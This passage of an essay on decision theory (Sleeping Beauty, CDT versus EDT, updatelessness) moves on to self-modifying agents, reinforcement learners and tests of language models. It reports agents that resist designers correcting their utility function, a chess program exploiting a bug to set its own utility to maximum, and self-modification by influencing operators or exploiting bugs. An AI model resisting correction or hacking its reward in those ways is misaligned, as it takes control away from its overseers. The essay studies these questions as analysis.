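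He thinks people expect plans and acts to agree because they imagine an agent that controls all its acts at once. At the first stage, the agent can't directly control its later bet, so it doesn't matter that some other combination of acts would have paid more. In the same way, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't bring about mutual cooperation alone.

The example relies on a version of causal decision theory that Schwarz calls best-equilibrium CDT. To be permissible, an act must still be best, by causal reckoning, once the agent expects to perform it. Among the acts that meet this condition, the theory allows only those with the highest expected value given that the agent performs them. A more permissive version allows every act that meets the condition. Under that version, apart from some unusual cases, an agent can carry out any plan it could rationally choose.

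Schwarz does not apply best-equilibrium CDT to Beauty, and he sets the absent-minded driver aside because the driver's beliefs change in unusual ways. But the theory would let Beauty choose between her two pure policies in the A/B game. Both A and B pass the first check. If she presses A, she expects to press it at the other awakening too and get 2, whereas if she presses B, she expects to get 1. She would therefore press A without having to plan ahead or bind herself.

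However, this rule can select the worse policy when it is combined with thirding. Suppose someone offers the driver $1.50 at every intersection to end his trip. Always accepting and always refusing are both ratifiable. Under the best-equilibrium rule, he refuses because he values refusing at $1.60, but refusing averages only $1.33. The error arises because the rule compares the policies as an EDT thirder would, and so counts the second intersection twice.

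A reader's comment on Schwarz's second post describes a case in which CDT does badly without any memory loss. An agent picks one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next. A predictor has foreseen which box he will end up with and left it empty. She has put $100 in the one after it and a bill for $100 in the third. Whatever he expects to do, CDT values exchanging at $40 more than keeping. So he exchanges, gets an empty box, and loses $60 that he could have saved by binding himself to keep his first choice. Thirding plays no part in this incentive to bind. Schwarz concedes that CDT requires the exchange if the predictor can foresee even how the agent's indecision ends, and he finds the case worrying.

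### Wanting a binding and acting as if one had it

The argument from instability applies to an agent that can still rewrite itself. It does not show that an agent that missed the chance should act as if it had done so. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* holds that sufficiently powerful agents would rewrite themselves to be roughly updateless, "but only for future decisions". In its example, Omega offers an agent $10 if a coin lands tails, and pays $1,000 on heads if the agent would have refused the $10. Before the toss, being disposed to refuse is worth $500 on average, while being disposed to accept is worth $5. An agent that knows this would rewrite itself to refuse if it could, but an agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails gains nothing by refusing.

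Anyone who thinks it should still do so needs a reason that doesn't depend on an earlier commitment. The table lists three such reasons, along with the commitment itself for comparison.

| Reason to turn down the $10 after tails | Does it apply without an earlier commitment? |
|---|---|
| An earlier self committed the agent | No |
| The agent also cares about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads | Yes, if its choice here affects or is evidence about what happens there |
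| The agent may be a simulation that Omega runs on heads | Yes, if it wants the real agent to have the money |
| The agent rejects every rule that updates because of its results in other cases | Yes, but the agent still has to choose a prior |

These reasons lead to different behaviour if Omega replaces the coin with a digit of pi. An agent that has always known the digit never had an earlier self that stood to gain from committing. It may also find it hard to care about a world in which the digit is different, because no such world is possible.

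DiGiovanni accepts that persuading oneself to be updateless can be worthwhile beforehand. He objects to using this as a justification when no earlier self existed to benefit. He also suspects that people mistake intentions for commitments. If someone could still have decided otherwise, carrying out the intention may cost them money without bringing the benefit of a real commitment.

A CDT thirder has less need to act as if bound than an agent with a mismatched pair, because wherever the theorem applies, she can already accept the best policy when she wakes. A CDT halver facing Hitchcock's bookie, for example, would have to refuse a bet she thinks is in her favour.

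| Position | A CDT thirder who presses B | A CDT halver who loses to Hitchcock's bookie |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from instability | Would count against her pair, but only because she expects to press B | Counts against her pair |
| Arntzenius and colleagues | She is at fault only if she could have planned to press A | She is not at fault if she couldn't bind herself |
| Meacham | It counts against her rules that they permit B | It counts against her rules that they require the losing bets |
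| Hedden and DiGiovanni | She is not at fault on waking, but may have been on Sunday | She is not at fault on waking, but may have been on Sunday |

The instability argument is stronger against the halver, since no remembered plan would stop her from taking the bets. Where a plan is not enough for the thirder either, as in the three-box problem, the trouble comes from CDT.

### The argument from the majority

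Wei Dai expects that most later agents will have stopped updating on their position. This suggests another argument, that if updating were a correct way of forming beliefs, it would hardly be so rare. DiGiovanni replied that those agents had been committed to not updating by their predecessors, and that nobody had done this to him.

He explains in his reply why the numbers carry little weight. Courts sometimes tell jurors to disregard a confession that the police obtained improperly. Even if every juror obeyed, that would not show that confessions are no evidence of guilt, because the rule serves the purposes of the people who made it. Predecessors likewise bind their successors to get better results by their own standards, whether or not the successors' updated credences would have been accurate.

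Dai's prediction may also be more about how agents act than what they believe. A Beauty who has bound herself to buy tickets only for less than 2/3 can still have a credence of 1/3 in heads when she wakes. If most later agents are like her, they will still update on their position but will no longer act on the resulting credence.

The argument would also count against ordinary learning. An agent that rewrites itself before a counterfactual mugging will not act on the news that the coin landed tails. If many agents do this, very few will let such news guide their choices. But hardly anyone would conclude from this that an agent who sees the coin land tails is wrong to believe it did.

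The prediction is also less secure for some pairs than for others. A CDT thirder who faced only additive games would have no reason to stop updating, and neither would her successors. Her reasons to stop come mainly from predictors and from games like counterfactual mugging, where a double halver has similar reasons. So even if Dai is right about the majority, that doesn't support double halving over thirding. And if such updating is right only for agents with self-regarding values, as Dai allows, its rarity would only reflect how few such agents remain.

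## Artificial agents that can edit their own dispositions

The drug that erases Beauty's memory of Monday and the machine that duplicates a person are fictional, but software engineers routinely do similar things to programs. An operator can run many identical instances of one program, none of which can tell which instance it is. If every session starts from the same saved state, the program remembers nothing of earlier sessions, just as the driver at his second intersection doesn't remember the first.

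A developer can also put a program in a simulated situation to see what it does. If the program can't distinguish this test from real use, it is in the same position as an agent that may be a predictor's simulation. Suppose the developer runs nine tests for every real run. A program that reasons as a thirder then has a credence of 9/10 that it is in a test, where its act matters mainly because of how the developer responds to the result.

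Programs may also be able to change themselves. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any agent that is part of its environment and can act on it in many ways can in principle alter its own source code. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, mention that an agent may also modify itself indirectly, by influencing a human operator or exploiting bugs.

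### A formal model of self-modification

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent chooses an action at each step, and the environment responds with a percept, which is whatever the agent observes next. One part of the action affects the world, and the other sets the policy that the agent will follow from the next step on. An agent that chooses its current policy leaves itself unchanged. In a variant, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and its later self does whatever is best by that function.

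Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, which is less than 1. The model compares three ways of valuing an action, all of which have the form

E[u(h′) + γ × V(h′)],

where h′ is the history after the action and the next percept, u is a utility function, and V is the value of everything that follows. They differ in whose utility function the agent uses and which policy it expects to follow later.

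| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow later | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have after the edit | Present or future | Seeks edits that make it easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to edits |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one the edit installs | Makes only harmless edits |

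Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent submits the command because its future self will then give every position the highest possible score, which leaves the agent with no reason to play well.

An ignorant agent expects to keep following its present policy however it edits itself. It therefore values a harmful edit the same as no edit, and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent leaves its utility function alone. If it plays games, for example, it expects that a successor satisfied with any move would win fewer of them.

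According to the theorem about realistic agents, if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Suppose a successor policy would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so it expects this successor to achieve less utility than one that always acts well, and it doesn't install the worse policy. The same argument applies each time an installed policy chooses its own successor. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach through its own choices.

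This stability can be unwelcome, because a realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned, the agent would rather stop learning, much as Dai's selfish agents would rather stop their concern from narrowing. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

### Why the theorem leaves out copies and predictors

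The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs about its next percept don't depend on which edits it has made. Everitt and colleagues call this modification independence, and consider it reasonable if nothing outside the agent can inspect its internals.

Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption. If an agent edits itself before the prediction and the toss so that it will pay $100 on tails, the edit causes it to receive $10,000 on heads. An agent with modification-independent beliefs would expect the same amount on heads with or without the edit. It would therefore consider only the possible $100 loss and decline an edit worth $4,950 on average.

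Ordinary models of this kind can represent some predictors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), note that they can represent Newcomb's problem if the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, because the payoff then depends statistically on the act alone. The models have difficulty when the payoff depends on the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

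The model also excludes memory loss. A policy maps the agent's whole history to an action, and that history gets longer at every step, so the agent never has the same evidence twice. The model therefore cannot represent Beauty or the driver.

The theorem gives an agent a reason to protect its goals, but not its pair of rules for belief and choice. A CDT Beauty who expects to press B in the A/B game gains 1 by switching to EDT with double halving, without changing her utility function. A realistic agent judges edits by their real consequences, using its current utility function, so it would favour this change. The tiling results of Demski and colleagues allow the value of one choice to depend on others, but they require strong assumptions about what the agent knows about itself.

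### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume a perfect optimiser. Finding the best policy can be NP-hard when memory is imperfect, so a real program in Beauty's position may have to use a suboptimal one. Tětek and colleagues keep the formal model and study what happens when the agent makes small errors.

"Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify" considers four flaws an agent may have: it may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future too heavily. If the agent can edit itself, the possible loss from choosing suboptimal actions grows exponentially over time until it reaches the maximum possible loss. The possible losses from the other three flaws don't grow over time.

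The growth comes from discounting. Suppose the agent accepts any plan whose discounted value is within ε of the best. A loss of δ at step t reduces the plan's initial value by only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ, so the agent may install a successor that will lose as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at that step. The loss can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is the value of getting the highest utility at every step from then on.

For example, with γ = 0.9, the agent can lose at most 10. The table gives the values from Tětek and colleagues' formulas for errors of 0.01.

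| Source of error | Limit on loss at step 1 | At step 23 | At step 45 | At step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions slightly worse than the best | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Each figure is the value that the agent could lose from that step onwards, as judged at that step. By step 67 a successor could be worthless, even though the original agent gave up no more than 0.01 by its own estimate. This may not matter to an agent that discounts the future because it values it less, but it should matter to its designers if they care about the later period and used discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

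In this model, an agent that chooses imperfectly but can't edit itself never loses more than ε, because its choices stay within ε of the best after every history. An agent that optimises a slightly wrong utility function perfectly keeps choosing well by that function, so it doesn't want to install a successor that departs further from it.

These are worst cases, and an ordinary agent might do much better. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and that no human can correct it. Like Everitt and colleagues, they assume modification independence, so their figures don't apply directly to cases with predictors or copies. The comparison with Beauty is therefore loose, but the two kinds of mistake look different for her too. If she makes her waking credence of 2/3 in tails permanent, she overpays by the same amount in every later experiment. If she chooses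 her successor carelessly, and each successor does the same, the loss need not stay constant.

### What training settles on

The policies of most artificial agents change through training, not through the agents choosing from a list of successors. Training can favour one policy over another without the agent comparing the two. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward.

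Bell and colleagues study cases where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. In their example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days these are, so they treat the car the same every day, and careful driving looks good. Once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are careful, drivers cut them off more often. The trial therefore correctly measures the effect of driving carefully on a single day, but not the effect of adopting careful driving as a policy.

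Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner never stops exploring any action, its estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and it eventually chooses the highest-valued action almost always. They prove that if the learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. If another action were better under that policy, the learner would eventually discover this and change its policy.

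In one version of Newcomb's problem, an opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's chance of taking only that box, and taking both boxes always adds 5. A learner that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so it earns the most by always taking one. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Always taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy, so a learner that converges earns 5 instead of 10.

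Bell and colleagues also discuss a coordination game with the same payoffs as the A/B game, in which the learner plays against an opponent that draws its action from the learner's policy. The ratifiable policies are the three that a CDT Beauty could accept, including always choosing B.

A learner can get stuck there. If it favours B and tries A with probability ε, so does its opponent. Trying A then earns 2ε on average, while B earns 1 − ε. As long as ε is below 1/3, A looks worse, and further experience confirms it. The learner never tests a change of policy, so it can't discover that both players would do better with A.

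The learner does even worse in the duplication example, where each copy can pay 1 to give the other 3. Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria. Paying always costs the payer 1, so a learner that converges ends up refusing and earns nothing instead of 2. This result depends on the copies randomizing independently. If both used the same random numbers, the learner would earn 2 whenever it paid and nothing whenever it refused, so it would learn to pay.

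Exploring less can help a learner. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that stops trying to take both boxes may keep taking one, because its estimate of the value of taking both never becomes accurate. But an inaccurate estimate could also make it settle on a poor policy.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the case of the man whom Death will meet in one of two cities, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that always favours one action, apart from occasional exploration, can't converge on that. Bell and colleagues ran learners on a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −10, and the opponent plays with the same probabilities as the learner. The learners kept cycling, and for one type the cycles grew longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never converge, but have not proved it.

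They leave imperfect memory to later work. The driver's case, in a calculation that is not in their paper, suggests what to expect there, at least for a learner that averages the final payoffs it receives after each action. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 and makes 900 trips. He exits 300 times at the first intersection, for 0 each, and 200 times at the second, for 4 each, so his average after exiting is 800/500, or 1.6. He continues 600 times at the first intersection, and those trips pay 1,200 in total. He continues 400 times at the second, and those trips pay 1 each, which adds another 400. His average after continuing is 1,600/1,000, also 1.6.

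Those are the values that a CDT thirder gives to the two acts. The learner has no credence about where it is, but a trip that reaches two intersections adds two entries to its records, so that trip counts twice in its averages. A learner that updates its estimates differently might not get the same figures.

Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid the problem. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners typically converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents a different kind of learner for simple Newcomb-like problems. It plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected payoff across a set of possible models.

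Oesterheld (2019) examines an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's action. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate that expected value. A developer who scores each act by its causal effects could therefore get CDT-like behaviour from an agent that uses EDT to pursue the score.

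### Tests of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can answer questions about these problems. The main test is DTBench, which grew out of a question set that Caspar Oesterheld and several co-authors released in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench now has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about copies, predictors and similar agents. Of these, 407 have a correct answer and test whether a model understands the theories. The other 130 are about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

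*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 98% on the questions that have correct answers, compared with 40% for random guessing. A second expert checked every question, and Cooper and colleagues expect a perfect reasoner to score at or very near 100%. So the best models can already work out what CDT and EDT recommend in most of these cases, though this doesn't show which theory they would follow.

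The attitude questions come closer to that. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the model sees between two and thirteen options, reasons step by step, and answers with the letter of its choice. The scorer then marks whether the answer agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither. The two agreement rates therefore needn't add up to 100%, and a model that agrees with EDT on most questions may be following some other theory that gives the same answers.

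One example in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) is an attitude question about two exact copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where one chooses first but the other doesn't see the choice. The possible answers are "cooperate" and "defect". Another example, which has a correct answer, asks whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before she faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

The sleep mask is a simple form of binding. It could earn an EDT agent the million by keeping her from seeing what is in the boxes. A correct answer to such a question shows an understanding of why an agent might restrict its later self. But the question is about Alice, and none of the questions these works describe requires a model to choose or rewrite its own decision rule.

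They also do not test matched pairs, since that would require questions about self-locating credence and bets as well as predictors. If a model gives heads a credence of 1/3 when asked about Beauty and recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, it seems to have endorsed thirding and EDT, a mismatched pair. An agent with that pair would pay up to 4/5 for Beauty's ticket. But an updateless agent, or a CDT thirder that thinks it may be a simulation, could give the same two answers. Offering the ticket at 0.75 would help tell them apart, since only the EDT thirder should buy it.

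### Endorsing a rule and acting on it

A model that recommends a rule may not follow it when making a decision. The June 2025 blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that the reasons a model gives for its choice may not be its actual reasons. Its pilot results suggest that models cooperate with a twin less readily than they take one box, although the two problems have a similar structure. A model that has read many discussions of Newcomb's problem could know the popular answer without applying the reasoning behind it elsewhere.

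*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* studies behaviour more directly, measuring how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer to Newcomb-like questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. The paper finds that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

This resembles evidential reasoning, but under EDT a similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is fairly high. In the duplication example, a selfish EDT copy pays only if paying raises by more than 1/3 its credence that the other pays. If the other player will match its choice with probability m, whatever that choice is, m must be above 2/3. Agreement on a questionnaire may also be weak evidence that two models will match in this game. And a model might cooperate simply out of kinship with similar models, or because people in its training data would.

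A test of self-modification would have to give the model a real choice that affects what happens later. Before a series of sessions that share no memory, an experimenter could let the model pay to write an instruction that every session would receive. If the sessions offered Beauty's ticket at 0.75, an EDT thirder should pay up to 0.125 per experiment for an instruction that reliably stopped the sessions from buying it. A CDT thirder should pay nothing, because its later sessions would refuse the ticket anyway. The experimenter could then compare the amount the model pays with its statements about decision theory and its behavior in the later sessions.

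### When an agent has reason to edit itself

An agent has an incentive to edit its rules only if it can foresee the problem, can make a lasting change, and expects the benefits of that change to outweigh the drawbacks. Each condition can fail in an ordinary artificial system.

To decide whether to edit its dispositions, an agent needs to foresee both the situation it will face and what it would do there without the edit. An agent that starts each session in the middle of the problem may have no chance to do this. By CDT's standard, an edit also comes too late to influence a forecast that a rival has already made from a model's published weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

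To benefit from rewriting its dispositions, an agent needs some control over its later instances. A program that can change its running copy gains little if the operator restores the original before the next session. But a program without access to its code can still affect later sessions if it can leave them a note, and a note is all that a CDT thirder needs in the A/B game. An operator who wants the better result can put the same note in the instructions that all instances receive, which removes the agent's reason to seek a deeper change.

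An agent often gains little by rewriting its rules. If a rewrite cost 10, an EDT thirder offered tickets at 0.75 would need 80 experiments to recover that, even if the successor turned out to be no worse than it looked. The gain could still be large enough to justify a rewrite if the agent's belief rule and decision rule were mismatched, it had many copies and it bet often.

Developers can change an agent's rules even if the agent meets none of these conditions. They choose the rewards and training problems, so they can move a model towards CDT or EDT whether or not it would have chosen the change, and they may do so unintentionally.
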